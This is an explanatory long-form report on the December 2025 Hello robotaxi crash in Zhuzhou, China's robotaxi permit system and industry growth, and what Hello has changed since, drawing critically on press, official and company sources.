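# The Hello robotaxi crash in Zhuzhou and the turn to safety in China's robotaxi industry

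## How did robotaxis come to operate in Chinese cities?

A robotaxi is a self-driving taxi that passengers hail through an app. By late 2025 several Chinese companies carried paying passengers in robotaxis, many with nobody in the driver's seat, in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou, Shenzhen, Wuhan and other cities. Two failures followed within four months. On 6 December 2025 a robotaxi run by Hello, a Shanghai bike-sharing company, struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, a city in Hunan province. On the evening of 31 March 2026 at least 100 cars of Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the internet company Baidu, stopped on roads in Wuhan. By late April China had reportedly frozen new robotaxi permits.

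Until then, companies had usually reported their progress by the number of rides completed, vehicles deployed and cities served. This practice stems in large part from how China grants robotaxis permission to drive.

### How the car drives, and who watches it

A robotaxi does most of the work of driving with its own sensors and computer. Pony AI's *Overseas Regulatory Announcement* (2026), which contains the annual report of the Guangzhou operator Pony.ai, describes one design. The company's current model carries nine lidar units (sensors that measure distance with laser beams), 14 cameras and four radars. It locates itself using satellite positioning, motion sensors and a high-definition map. An onboard computer repeatedly detects and classifies the objects around the car, estimates the paths each of them might take, and picks a route, a speed and a lane. Older systems relied heavily on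 hand-written rules, while newer ones learn more of the task from recorded and simulated driving, which makes it cheaper to move into an unfamiliar city.

If something fails while a Pony.ai car is driving normally, the car switches to a degraded mode and drives itself to a safe place. If the fault is too serious for that, it enters a minimal risk condition, the state an automated car adopts when it cannot safely continue. For Pony.ai, this means at least stopping in the lane without a collision. Engineers therefore treat a stopped car as the safe result, although a car stopped in a live traffic lane obstructs everyone behind it.

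Robotaxis are Level 4 (L4) on a scale of driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a person remains responsible for the driving. At Level 3, the system drives, but a person must be ready to take over. A Level 4 system does all the driving without human help, within set areas and conditions, and a Level 5 system would do so on any road. The levels describe how a person and the system divide the driving, not how well the system drives.

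People still supervise Level 4 cars, either from inside the car or remotely. An onboard safety operator can take over the driving. A remote operator watches several cars over a data link from a control centre, and how far they can intervene varies. The Wire China, in an overview of the industry from early 2026, describes remote staff who take over when necessary, whereas Pony.ai's remote staff cannot steer or brake. They suggest a new route or tell the car to pull over, for example when a road has closed. An onboard operator who sees a pedestrian step out can brake at once, while a remote operator depends on the data link and may be watching another car.

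A taxi described as "driverless" may still carry staff. When Shanghai opened a trial of "driverless" taxis to the public in July 2024, each car had a safety operator in the front passenger seat, while cars in Wuhan already ran with no staff on board, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai all set to launch robotaxi tests* (2024).

### The permit steps

A company must obtain a series of permits before it can charge fares for robotaxi rides. Shanghai's permit system is one of the clearest. The table follows the Shanghai Municipal Government's *上海市智能网联汽车测试与应用管理办法* (2021), the city's order on testing and using automated vehicles, which has been in force since February 2022.

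| Step | Who may ride | Fares | What the company needs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road testing | Trained test staff | No | Trials at a closed test site and a safety declaration that the city confirms |
| Demonstration application | Passengers | No | A set distance or time in road testing, with no traffic violation and no accident caused by the car |
| Demonstration operation | Passengers | Yes, at rates set out in advance | The same clean record in demonstration application, plus a transport licence or a licensed partner |
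| Commercial operation | Passengers | Yes | A full transport licence, a vehicle with national product approval or its equivalent, and ordinary registration |

Until the end of demonstration operation, the cars run on temporary plates and on roads the city has chosen, and the city can end a company's activity after a serious accident. In commercial operation, the city may still cap the number of cars. The transport licence requirement also gives taxi companies a way into the industry. Dazhong, a Shanghai taxi firm, formed a partnership with Baidu in October 2022 and obtained one of the city's first demonstration permits the following April, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025).

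Companies generally go through these steps twice, first with an operator in the car and then without one. Wuxi's rules, the *无锡市智能网联汽车道路测试与示范应用管理实施细则*, divide each stage into a mode with a driver and a mode without one, and require companies to advance level by level. The names of the stages vary from place to place. In Beijing, a company that has completed road tests, demonstration application and a safety evaluation applies for what the city calls a road application pilot, according to China Justice Observer.

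Approval can take years. Pony.ai began offering rides in Shanghai in July 2021 but received its permit for paid driverless service there only in July 2025. Cities have no large-scale system for recognising each other's permits, so a company entering a new city starts again from road tests with safety operators, according to the brokerage news feed Longport. That may overstate the case a little, since Shanghai's order allows a company to shorten its tests if it has run similar ones elsewhere. Pony.ai reports that it has cut the technical work of entering a new city from six months to half a month, so for a company in its position, the permits take far longer than the engineering.

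The term "commercial" is also ambiguous. Pony.ai describes its Shanghai permit of July 2025 as one for fully driverless commercial service, while the city calls the same class of permit a demonstration operation licence. It covers paid rides in designated zones, and some of the cars still had staff in the passenger seat when the service opened, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai rolls out commercial robotaxi service* (2025). When the electric-car maker Xpeng won a licence for demonstration operations in Guangzhou in October 2026, China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) still described that stage as the last major test before approval for commercial operation.

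### Ministries and cities

National ministries set the general rules, and cities make most of the decisions within them. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology controls product approval, which determines which vehicle models may enter the market. The Ministry of Public Security oversees road traffic, and the Ministry of Transport oversees taxi services. In 2021 the national government issued trial rules for road testing and demonstration application, and cities added their own detailed rules. The draft *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则* (2026), from the Xiamen Bureau of Industry and Information Technology, shows the usual local division of responsibilities. The industry bureau coordinates and checks product approval, the transport bureau manages demonstration operation, and the traffic police issue temporary plates and handle accidents.

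In November 2023 the ministries added two measures of their own, both more cautious than what some cities already allowed. One was a pilot scheme to give Level 3 and Level 4 models product approval and then let them onto a limited set of roads. The lawyers 段, 王 and colleagues (2023) point out in *《关于开展智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点工作的通知》解读* that a safety operator had to sit in the driver's seat.

The other, the Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), covered transport services. It requires one safety operator on board every "highly" automated taxi. "Fully" automated taxis may use remote operators instead, in designated areas and with the city government's approval, provided there is at least one operator for every three cars. In China's national classification, "highly automated" means Level 4, so on a literal reading every Level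 4 taxi would need an operator on board. City pilots have nevertheless allowed Level 4 taxis without one, probably because the guidelines apply to vehicles with national product approval, whereas pilot cars run on temporary plates under local permits. The guidelines also let local transport departments set stricter requirements.

No national law yet settles how robotaxis may operate in China. A revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on automated vehicles had its first reading in August 2026 and was still a draft that November, according to the guide *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026). For most of the industry's history, a robotaxi company's prospects have therefore depended on how willing individual city governments were to let it operate.

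### Why everyone counted cars and cities

Many cities were very willing to host robotaxis. The central government had named autonomous driving a key technology in its Made in China 2025 plan of 2015, and local officials had reason to show results. China Daily's *Flexible policies bode well for driverless vehicles* counted more than 50 cities with pilot policies by the spring of 2025. Official and state-media accounts emphasize firsts. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025) opens with China's first batch of plates for road-testing connected vehicles, issued in March 2018 for a 5.6-kilometre stretch of road. In April 2022 Beijing granted what CGTN's *Baidu, Pony AI granted China's first driverless robotaxi permits in Beijing* (2022) called the country's first driverless permits. They covered 60 square kilometres, where Baidu planned to start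 with ten cars. Wuhan competed by regulating lightly and became Baidu's largest testing ground.

By 2025, the three leading companies were Pony.ai, WeRide and Baidu, whose service is called Apollo Go (Luobo Kuaipao in Chinese). Pony.ai ended that year with about 1,160 robotaxis, and WeRide had a similar number. Newcomers included Xpeng, Huawei and the ride-hailing platform Caocao, which aimed for 100,000 cars worldwide by 2030. Hello entered in June 2025 with money from the battery maker CATL and the payments company Ant Group, and aimed for as many as 50,000 cars by 2027.

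The economics of robotaxis have only recently pushed companies to build large fleets. Pony.ai's earlier models cost more than a million yuan each, and its finance chief, Leo Haojun Wang, told The Wire China that each additional car then meant a larger loss. Its latest generation costs 70 per cent less than the previous one. With cheaper cars, a bigger fleet starts to make sense because it spreads the cost of software and control-room staff over more rides. It also gathers more driving data, and Shaoshan Liu of the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics for Society expects the company with the most data to win.

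Profit was not yet a good measure of a robotaxi company's progress. Robotaxis compete with more than seven million ride-hailing drivers, who charge as little as 63 yuan (about $9) for a 30-kilometre trip in Shenzhen. Pony.ai and WeRide each lost about 1.1 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2025. Goldman Sachs estimated the Chinese robotaxi market at $54 million in 2026 and $47 billion in 2035. Companies asking investors to pay for the years in between had little to show them except growth. Baidu, for example, told investors in November 2025 that it had delivered more than three million rides in a quarter. City governments could also point to a large fleet as evidence of leadership, though neither ride counts nor fleet size measured how safely the cars drove.

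### The dispute of 2024 and the easing of 2025

The expansion of robotaxis first met opposition over jobs. By the summer of 2024 Baidu had more than 500 robotaxis in Wuhan and planned to add 1,000 by the end of the year. It also discounted fares heavily. *China's gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024), a Bloomberg report published by Fortune, describes a ride of almost ten kilometres that cost about 14 yuan after a discount of nearly 26, roughly a third of the price of a comparable trip in a premium car from the ride-hailing company Didi. A Wuhan taxi company protested in a public statement that the technology was making the lower class go hungry, and called for tighter limits on where the cars could go. The robotaxis were few compared with the city's estimated 24,000 taxi drivers, but their fares undercut ride-hailing drivers, many of whom had taken up the work after losing other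 jobs.

The first widely reported collision came during this argument, on 7 July 2024, when an Apollo Go car hit a pedestrian in Wuhan. Baidu said the car had started to move on a green light and made "minor contact" with someone crossing on red, according to Caixin's *Baidu Robotaxi Accident Shines Spotlight on Safety of Unmanned Cars* (2024). The Wire China reports that the man had minor injuries. If Baidu's account is right, the pedestrian broke the rules, but crossing on red is common in cities and a robotaxi has to cope with it. Residents complained that the cars drove so cautiously that they held up traffic, and nicknamed them "silly radishes", a play on Apollo Go's Chinese name.

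Wuhan's government reduced its support after the protests, which slowed Apollo Go's spread across the city. The industry elsewhere also went through what Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) calls a prolonged regulatory lull, though it never stopped completely. Shanghai had issued its first driverless demonstration permits on 4 July 2024 and went ahead with free public rides that month in a 68-square-kilometre zone. Xinhua's *Beijing Passes Regulations to Support, Govern Autonomous Driving Technologies* (2025) reported that Beijing's municipal legislature passed a regulation for vehicles at Level 3 and above on 31 December 2024, in force from 1 April 2025.

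The easing sped up in 2025. Shanghai allowed paid driverless rides in July. In October Pony.ai got a permit for all of Shenzhen, where it had previously worked district by district. In November it was running paid driverless services in Beijing, Guangzhou and Shenzhen. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, told investors that month that robotaxis had reached a tipping point.

In August 2025 an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger drove into a construction pit in Chongqing. The passenger was unharmed, but the accident is in one respect more troubling than the Wuhan collision, because no other road user's mistake helps to explain it and a Level 4 system is supposed to detect holes in the road. The expansion continued after both accidents. Hello began a trial in Zhuzhou late that autumn, and within weeks one of its cars was in a crash that, an industry insider told Caixin, may have been the first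 in China in which a robotaxi caused serious injury.

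## What happened in Zhuzhou on 6 December 2025?

On the morning of Saturday 6 December 2025, a Hello robotaxi struck two people near a pedestrian crossing in Zhuzhou. One of them lay trapped under the car until bystanders and police officers lifted it, and both victims went to hospital. Other details come only from a few official remarks, videos posted online and press reports that partly contradict each other.

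The police have confirmed little in public. They told the news outlet Jimu News that they received an emergency call at about 10 a.m. and that police and ambulances went to the scene, as Zhang reported five days later in *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou*. Ngo (2025), in *China's first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care*, also cites unnamed "local authorities" as saying that the car was travelling south and had just passed the crossing.

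Some details come only from video. In *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*, Zhou and Lin describe footage of a car marked "Hello Autonomous Driving" standing at a crossing while bystanders and police lift it. Zhang gives the car's number as 3009, based on the videos. According to Ngo, the trapped person was wearing a helmet and bleeding from the face. Pedestrians rarely wear helmets but electric scooter riders often do, so the person may have been riding or pushing a scooter. This does not appear in any report, and the press describes both victims as pedestrians.

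Ngo reports that the victims were a man and a woman. Staff at the Hunan Provincial Hospital of Traditional Chinese Medicine told several outlets that both had received treatment there. *A Cornered Beast*, Sun's critical article about Hello from June 2026, places the crash on Yanjiang Road. The article relies heavily on unnamed sources and misdates the crash to June 2025, so its details need some caution.

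### Where the accounts conflict

Reports differ on where the car was relative to the crossing. The video shows it stopped at the crossing, while the statement Ngo cites places it just past. Both may be roughly right, since a moving car can come to rest beyond the point of impact. The point of impact matters more than where the car stopped, because Chinese law requires drivers to stop for people on a crossing. The Wire China writes that the car ran over the two people at the crossing. Sun says they were crossing normally when the car suddenly left its path and hit them. Zhang, Ngo, and Zhou and Lin, who all wrote that December, do not mention a swerve.

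Accounts of the injuries differ too. The Wire China reports that the hospital confirmed to local media that both victims were in intensive care, and Ngo agrees. All About Industries' *Robotaxi accident at the worst possible moment*, published two days after the crash, mentions only one person in intensive care and cites the website CarNewsChina. But CarNewsChina's headline mentioned two people in intensive care, so All About Industries probably misread it. Zhang wrote on 11 December that hospital staff had given no details of the victims' condition. Both people probably needed intensive care, although the evidence is local media's reports of what the hospital said. Searches up to early December 2026 found no later news of either victim.

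It is also unclear who stopped the service. Hello's customer service told Zhou and Lin that the company had suspended operations in Zhuzhou. The Hello app still offered autonomous rides there and in Liyang, a city in Jiangsu province, but attempts to book one returned an "out of service" message. But The Wire China and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1538* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, say that the authorities suspended Hello in Zhuzhou. *哈啰Robotaxi再获1亿美元融资* (赵, 2026) says that Zhuzhou halted all driverless vehicles.

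The first two versions could both be correct, since Hello may have stopped its cars at once and the city may then have ordered them to stay off the road. Zhuzhou has no power over traffic in Liyang, so Hello or Liyang presumably imposed the halt there. The claim about all driverless vehicles has the weakest support. Only 赵 makes it, in a single sentence nine months after the event, and searches found no published order confirming it. Sun reports that Hello's service in Zhuzhou had not resumed by May 2026, and the AI Incident Database still listed it as suspended in June.

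### Possible causes

Several partial explanations of the crash have circulated, all weakly sourced. Residents told Zhou and Lin that days of heavy street sprinkling had left the city's roads slick. An unnamed person familiar with the matter told The Wire China that the road was wet from cleaning and that the car could not stop in time.

The wet road could well have contributed. Once the brakes are fully on, a car at speed *v* needs roughly *v*²/(2*μg*) to stop, where *μ* is the grip between tyres and road and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 40 km/h, that is about 9 metres on dry asphalt with a grip of 0.7, and about 16 metres if water reduces the grip to 0.4. These figures are illustrative because the car's speed is not public. Human drivers are supposed to slow down on slippery roads, so if the Hello car overran because of the water, its software was probably driving too fast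 for the conditions or braked too late. To tell which, investigators would need the car's speed and the times at which it detected the two people and began to brake.

OECD's *AI Failures in Hellobike* (2025), a page of machine-written notes on Chinese news articles from mid-December, gives another explanation, that the system failed to detect a fallen pedestrian on a wet road. That would make the crash mainly a perception problem. A person on the ground has a lower and less familiar shape than a person standing up, and a system trained on few such cases may not recognise one. However, the notes may misreport the original article, and the other accounts of the crash do not mention a fall before the collision.

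Sun also reports a supplier's allegation that, to save money, Hello fitted too few sensors on the underside of its robotaxis, which could leave them unable to detect objects low on the road. The allegation may not apply to the car in the crash, which Hello probably bought ready-made.

It is not publicly known whether a safety operator was in the car or whether a remote operator tried to intervene. According to Zhang, Hello's local head had said that drivers at a remote centre could take over at any time.

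### Whose car was it?

The car was very probably an Apollo RT6, the sixth-generation model in Apollo Go's fleet. Ngo writes that it was reportedly an RT6, and the AI Incident Database lists the same model. Zhou and Lin say that it was not an HR1, the model that Hello had unveiled in September 2025. The Wire China's unnamed source says that Hello acquired vehicles from Apollo Go. A machine-written summary attached to Caixin's article on the crash says that Hello had bought a batch of robotaxis from Baidu and that the car closely resembled Baidu's model. Baidu did not comment. All of these reports are consistent with an RT6, and none names another model.

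It is harder to tell whose software the car was running. Caixin's summary says that Hello's cars reportedly used Baidu's self-driving technology. That fits a former employee's statement to Zhou and Lin that Hello's team relied heavily on off-the-shelf technology and developed few algorithms of its own. But Zhou and Lin also report that Hello considered buying Baidu's high-precision maps and did not go ahead. Hello may therefore have run Baidu's software with maps from elsewhere, or put other software on Baidu's hardware.

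There is much less doubt that Hello ran the service. Passengers booked through its app, and Hello said it could control the fleet from its own operations centre. It runs its robotaxi business through Shanghai Zaofu Intelligent Technology (Zaofu), a joint venture with Ant Group and CATL. CarNewsChina called the car "Baidu's robotaxi" in its headline, which is probably right about the car's origin but misleading about who operated it.

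The car's origin also matters to other passengers and pedestrians, because a fault in the RT6's hardware or Baidu's software could exist in many of Baidu's own robotaxis. Baidu was running about 1,000 of them in 11 cities at the time, according to Ngo. If the fault was instead in Hello's maps, settings or supervision, it would reveal little about Apollo Go. The authorities reportedly asked every robotaxi operator to report on its emergency procedures.

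### The collision of 28 November

Eight days before the crash, another Hello robotaxi in Zhuzhou had hit a vehicle while carrying a passenger. According to Zhou and Lin, she said it then drove on for about 200 metres to her destination. Sun cites a social-media post saying the collision left "the door caved in", and reports that the car neither braked hard nor pulled over. The passenger noticed no sign that anyone had taken control remotely, but Hello's customer service later told her that a safety operator had intervened.

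China's traffic rules require a driver to stop immediately after a collision and preserve the scene. If the passenger is right that nobody intervened, the failure was technical, because the car either did not detect an impact strong enough to damage a door or was not programmed to stop after one. If customer service is right that a member of staff was involved, the fact that the car still carried on would be a failure of training or company procedure.

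A later Pony.ai case shows that a robotaxi may drive away even when its operator knows about a collision. On 1 June 2026 a driverless Pony.ai car in Beijing moved partly into the lane to its left and then braked suddenly. The car behind ran into it, and the robotaxi drove off, according to 快科技's *小马智行无人车撞车后直接驶离* (2026). Police found the robotaxi fully at fault for the collision. Pony.ai said that its remote operator knew about the impact, and that the car went on to stop in a safe area before ground staff took photographs and called the police. Moving a damaged car out of traffic can be sensible, but it removes evidence and may leave an injured person behind. The article notes that China still lacks clear rules on whether a driverless car should stay or move after a crash.

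Hello's service in Zhuzhou was still running on 6 December. The trial had begun in August, according to Zhang and to Zhou and Lin, but The Wire China describes it as only weeks old at the time of the crash. Zhang reports that 20 to 30 cars operated daily, and that Hello's robotaxis had covered more than 70,000 kilometres by August without an accident. Two collisions in eight days is a poor record for such a small fleet, though two are too few to give a reliable accident rate. Hello has not said what it checked or changed after the first collision.

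### What the investigation has made public

Police in Zhuzhou later collected evidence from Hello and commissioned technical tests of the car, according to the AI Incident Database. Legal responsibility for the crash is likely to depend on their decision on fault. Searches up to early December 2026 found no such decision, test results or official report on the crash. A decision may still exist, because Chinese traffic police normally give them to the people involved and do not have to publish them.

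Hello has also disclosed very little. In the week after the crash, its customer service said the company was cooperating with the investigation. Hello told a reporter from the financial outlet Yicai that it had no information to share yet, as 智通財經 (2025) relayed on 11 December. The Wire China reported early in 2026 that the company had not publicly addressed the accident or answered its questions. In September 2026 the robotaxi business's finance chief, Li Zhichao, described its safety systems to 赵 in general terms, but the resulting article gives no cause for the crash, and searches found no company statement that gives one.

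### The comparison with Cruise

The Wire China notes that people have compared the Zhuzhou crash with one in San Francisco in October 2023 involving Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but ran over her. The robotaxi then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her more than six metres. Zhang notes that she survived. The machine-written summary of Caixin's article wrongly says that she died and that the Zhuzhou crash happened in 2024.

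Published investigations showed why the Cruise car moved again. In a recall notice of November 2023, Cruise told the US road safety regulator that its software had detected the collision but mistaken it for a side impact. The car therefore tried to get out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over is often the right response to a minor scrape, but here the car dragged the woman and made her injuries worse. US regulators penalised Cruise for initially failing to disclose the dragging. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

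The Hello and Cruise crashes appear to have begun differently, since no report from Zhuzhou mentions another vehicle hitting the victims first. It is not known whether the Hello car behaved like the Cruise car after the impact. The footage that reporters describe shows the car only after it had stopped, so it doesn't show whether the car braked before the collision or kept moving with someone underneath. The car's sensor data and driving logs could probably show both.

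Once Cruise had identified the fault in its software, it could correct it, and other companies could check their own cars for the same fault. Chinese operators have no comparable public finding from Zhuzhou. Unless Hello or the police have shared the results privately, this is a particular problem for Apollo Go, whose fleet includes the model that was probably involved.

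## How well prepared was Hello, and what has it changed since?

Hello had been in the robotaxi business for about six months when its car hit the two pedestrians in Zhuzhou. It had a small trial fleet, little driving data of its own and a plan to put tens of thousands of cars on the road within two years. Since then it has begun producing its own model, the HR1, started tests in larger cities and appointed a chief safety officer. But most of the safety features it now promotes were part of the HR1's design before the crash.

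### From bicycles to robotaxis

Hello's original business, shared bicycles, made little money. According to the 2021 share prospectus that 赵 cites, Hello lost nearly 5 billion yuan between 2018 and 2020, and its gross margin on shared two-wheelers in 2020 was 6.7 per cent. Robotaxis offered a new source of growth. In Blue Whale News's *对话｜哈啰Robotaxi联创&CTO于乾坤* (2026), Yu Qiankun, the robotaxi business's co-founder and chief technology officer, said they also filled a gap in Hello's services. Its bicycles suit trips of about 3 kilometres and its shared electric bikes about 5, while robotaxis would cover city trips of 5 to 15.

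Yu dates the decision to March or April 2025. In June Hello, Ant Group and CATL founded Zaofu and committed more than 3 billion yuan (about $424 million) to it. Hello also approached more than a dozen carmakers, many of which doubted that it would ever buy the cars it talked about. Yu recalled that people looked at the company as if it were a swindler. Hello first spoke to Venucia, a brand of the carmaker Dongfeng Nissan, in July or August. On 11 September, at most about ten weeks later, it presented the HR1, which is based on Venucia's VX6 electric SUV.

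At the same event, Hello announced a target of 10,000 cars in more than ten cities, followed by 50,000 worldwide by 2027, according to Gasgoo's *Hello unveils first purpose-built Robotaxi 'HR1'* (2025). Pony.ai's fleet at the end of 2025, after years of testing, was less than a fortieth of the 2027 target. An executive at a leading self-driving company later told the technology outlet Leiphone that many ride-hailing firms set aggressive targets because they had never really run robotaxis and did not know how hard it was. Leiphone's *对话哈啰Robotaxi CTO于乾坤* (2026) says the executive was referring to Hello, among others.

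Leiphone itself gives the target as 10,000 cars in 2027. That may be the first stage of the original plan, or Hello may have lowered its target without announcing it. Even 10,000 is a long way off, since Hello had built just over 100 HR1s by September 2026.

### What Hello had behind it in Zhuzhou

The Zhuzhou trial, with 20 to 30 cars, probably began only two months after Zaofu was founded. By August 2025, Hello's robotaxis had driven about 70,000 kilometres, far too few to establish how often they would seriously injure someone. Yu has since said that the drivers in Hello's test fleet, some of them former ride-hailing drivers, each cover more than 10,000 kilometres a month, so one driver could cover 70,000 kilometres within seven months.

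In its favor, Hello had a clean record up to August and remote operators on duty. Its cars, and perhaps their software, probably came from Baidu, which had far more experience. Buying a proven system may well be safer for a newcomer than deploying an immature one of its own.

A company that buys its technology still has to know the technology's limits, choose where and in what weather to run it, and train people to supervise it. The accounts are less reassuring about Hello's readiness to do this. Zhou and Lin quote the former employee who described heavy reliance on off-the-shelf technology, and also a person familiar with the industry who thought Hello's short development period had left it little time to build up the necessary data. They note that Hello was still hiring for its self-driving team and had only recently signed agreements with Venucia, Alibaba Cloud, the chip company Horizon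 Robotics and the lidar maker Hesai, and they infer that it was still assembling its technology. Hello's partner CATL said after the crash that it had no part in daily operations, according to the machine-written summary of Caixin's article.

Yu answers the charge of inexperience by arguing that latecomers can skip other companies' mistakes. Hello, for example, could start with solid-state lidar and automotive-grade chips without first building cars with a large industrial computer in the boot. But he also conceded to Leiphone in the summer of 2026 that Hello still lacked data and variety of road situations, and was behind in test cases and staff. He thinks the rare cases an established company has collected over years are the hardest advantage to match quickly. The gap was presumably wider earlier, when Hello's cars were carrying passengers in Zhuzhou.

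### A new car and new cities

Hello kept expanding after the crash, though more slowly than it had planned. S&P Global's *CATL and Hellobike to launch first batch of Level 4 robo-taxis* reported that small batches were due by March 2026 and mass production by June. The first HR1 left Dongfeng Nissan's Guangzhou factory on 24 July, when volume production also began. According to 邵's *哈啰首台自研Robotaxi车型量产交付* (2026), Hello's chief executive, Yang Lei, said at the handover that the next phase of the robotaxi industry would be a contest of scale and commercial efficiency. He added that the partners had designed the car for mass production and profit from the first day.

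The car went from contract to first delivery in under a year. According to IT之家's *东风日产启辰×哈啰首台Robotaxi交付，CLTC续航510公里* (2026), engineers tested the body on a rig for the equivalent of several hundred thousand kilometres, and the battery passed 146 tests. These tests suggest that the car will withstand heavy use as a taxi, but they don't measure how well it drives itself.

Permission to use the cars has come more slowly. On 8 May 2026, nine days after reports of the national permit freeze, Hello applied to test in Changsha, the capital of Hunan, according to Soochow Securities' *智能汽车主线周报* (2026). In late July Yu told Blue Whale News that Hello was running a regular commercial service in Liyang, where bookings had stopped after the crash, and testing in Guangzhou and Changzhou. It had passed the closed-course exam in Shanghai and moved on to public roads there. Yu said Changsha, Wuhan, Hong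 Kong and Shenzhen were to follow, but did not list Zhuzhou.

By mid-November Hello had test permits in Guangzhou, Changzhou and some other cities but was still applying in Shenzhen, Changsha and Wuhan, according to *哈啰无人出租之前出过撞人事故，现在安全达标了吗？* (2026), an article on Sina Finance. If that is right, the Changsha application had been pending for six months, and Shenzhen, which Hello had named in July as one of the first two cities for regular HR1 service, had not yet approved tests. The crash may have made cities warier of Hello, but the permit freeze would have delayed any applicant, so the delay alone does not show that cities trust Hello less than its rivals.

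The start of regular service also seems to have slipped. Leiphone reported that Hello aimed to begin formal operation in the second half of 2026, but *晚上坐哈啰无人出租车，没有司机到底安不安全？* (2026), also on Sina Finance, says service will start gradually in the first half of 2027. Neither Sina article is a strong source, since both carry a notice that AI wrote them from public information, and they appeared within 20 seconds of each other under different account names, with similar praise for Hello. They may be promotional, which makes their admission that permits are unfinished a little more credible than their claims about safety.

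### Six kinds of backup

Hello's main safety claim is that the HR1 has redundancy, meaning a second component can take over when one fails. The company refers to six kinds, which the Sina articles list. The table shows them beside the equipment Gasgoo described in September 2025, almost three months before the crash.

| Backup | What it guards against | Equipment announced in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
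| Perception | A broken, dirty or dazzled sensor | Several types of sensor, with all-round camera coverage |
| Computing | A computer that crashes or overheats | Two automotive-grade controllers |
| Positioning | Loss of the satellite signal, as in a tunnel | Redundant inertial navigation, which tracks the car's own motion |
| Chassis | Failure of the brakes or steering | None mentioned |
| Power | Loss of an electricity supply | Two power supplies |
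| Communication | Loss of the mobile connection to the control centre | A 5G unit with two SIM cards |

Hello had therefore announced at least five of the six backups before anyone was hurt. By July 2026 it also claimed to have redundant braking, though it may have planned this from the start. The backups make sense for a car without a driver, but they are not a response to the Zhuzhou crash.

They also address a different kind of failure from the ones people have suggested as causes of the crash. A second computer helps if the first one breaks, but if both run the same software and it chooses too high a speed for a wet road, both will make the same mistake. The perception backup could help more, because cameras, lidar and radar struggle in different conditions and one may pick up a person another misses. Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist who won the 2007 Turing Award, told the financial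 outlet Yicai that no car can guarantee safe perception with a single type of sensor, as 肖 reports in *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (2026). He advises Hello's rival Caocao, and his remark supports using several types of sensor in general, not the HR1 in particular.

The HR1 carries eight lidars, one fewer than Pony.ai's current model, and 12 ultrasonic sensors, which detect objects close to the car. It also has sensors that pick up vibrations in the bodywork, which could presumably help it notice a knock like the one on 28 November 2025. Yu said Hello had fitted many lidars because this was its first generation, and that it was still testing whether the next generation needed as many. Fewer sensors would make the car cheaper but could reduce the overlap between them.

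The available descriptions of these backups all come from Hello, its partners or articles that repeat their claims. The closest thing to an outside check is Shanghai's closed-course exam, which is required for road testing, the first of the city's permit steps. Passing it suggests that the car can handle a set list of situations on a test track, but not whether the backup brakes or second computer would take over in time on a busy street. China's mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, should bring a more general check when it takes effect on 1 July 2027.

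### Software that learns from driving

Hello's driving software is "end-to-end", meaning a single trained model turns sensor data into driving commands, without separate programs for each step. It uses a diffusion model, a type of neural network that refines random noise step by step into a driving plan. Engineers also build in some knowledge of how experts drive.

This approach mainly guards against situations for which nobody thought to write a rule. It also lets Hello use ordinary navigation maps in many places, so the company can enter a new city with less preparation. Yu says that Hello rejected hand-written rules from the outset. This is hard to reconcile with reports that its cars in Zhuzhou used Baidu's technology, unless he means only the system Hello was developing for the HR1. If so, the software that now drives Hello's cars may share little with the software in the car that crashed,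 and we can infer little about the safety of one from the record of the other.

The drawback is that the model learns from bad driving as well as good. The Lowdown's *Why many ride hailing companies fail to build robotaxis*, an English summary of the Leiphone interview, reports that Hello's former ride-hailing drivers tend to drive aggressively, so Hello mixes in data from gentler drivers and corrects the model with further training. Hello uses little data from ordinary cars with driver assistance, because those cars have different sensors and their owners mostly repeat the same commute.

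Some dangers are too rare for any test fleet to meet often. Yu's examples include a truck dragging a felled tree across several lanes and a child's safety helmet lying in the road, which his cars came across only once in a year. Hello creates such scenes in simulation. In October 2026 it announced HelloWorld, a model that generates camera video and lidar data from a written description, as IT之家 reported in *哈啰Robotaxi发布生成式驾驶世界模型HelloWorld* (2026). An engineer can add a pedestrian crossing the road, change the path of the car in front, or switch the scene to rain or night.

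Of all Hello's announcements, this tool relates most closely to the suspected causes of the crash. It could help engineers test whether the software recognises a pedestrian in the rain. IT之家 does not mention whether it also simulates the longer stopping distance on a wet road, which would matter just as much if the car in Zhuzhou detected the two people but could not stop in time. Sifakis warns that simulated distance means little unless a company ties it to real driving and discloses the weather, traffic and vehicle settings it used. The report of the tool's launch contains no test results.

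Remote operators help with situations that the software still cannot handle. When a car detects a problem, it requests help from one of them. The two Sina articles differ on whether the operator then steps in immediately or advises the car on what to do. Either way, the arrangement works best when the car can stop and wait, for example at a blocked road. It is much less useful when the car fails to detect a pedestrian, because the car will not request help. Hello already had remote operators in Zhuzhou, and they did not prevent the crash.

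### What Hello says about Zhuzhou, and its critics

Yu's interviews in the summer of 2026 were a chance to explain what Hello had learned from the Zhuzhou crash. Both outlets' introductions describe Hello's entry into the industry without mentioning the crash, and The Lowdown's eight main points from the Leiphone conversation don't include it either. Both outlets edited the transcripts, so they may have cut an exchange about the crash.

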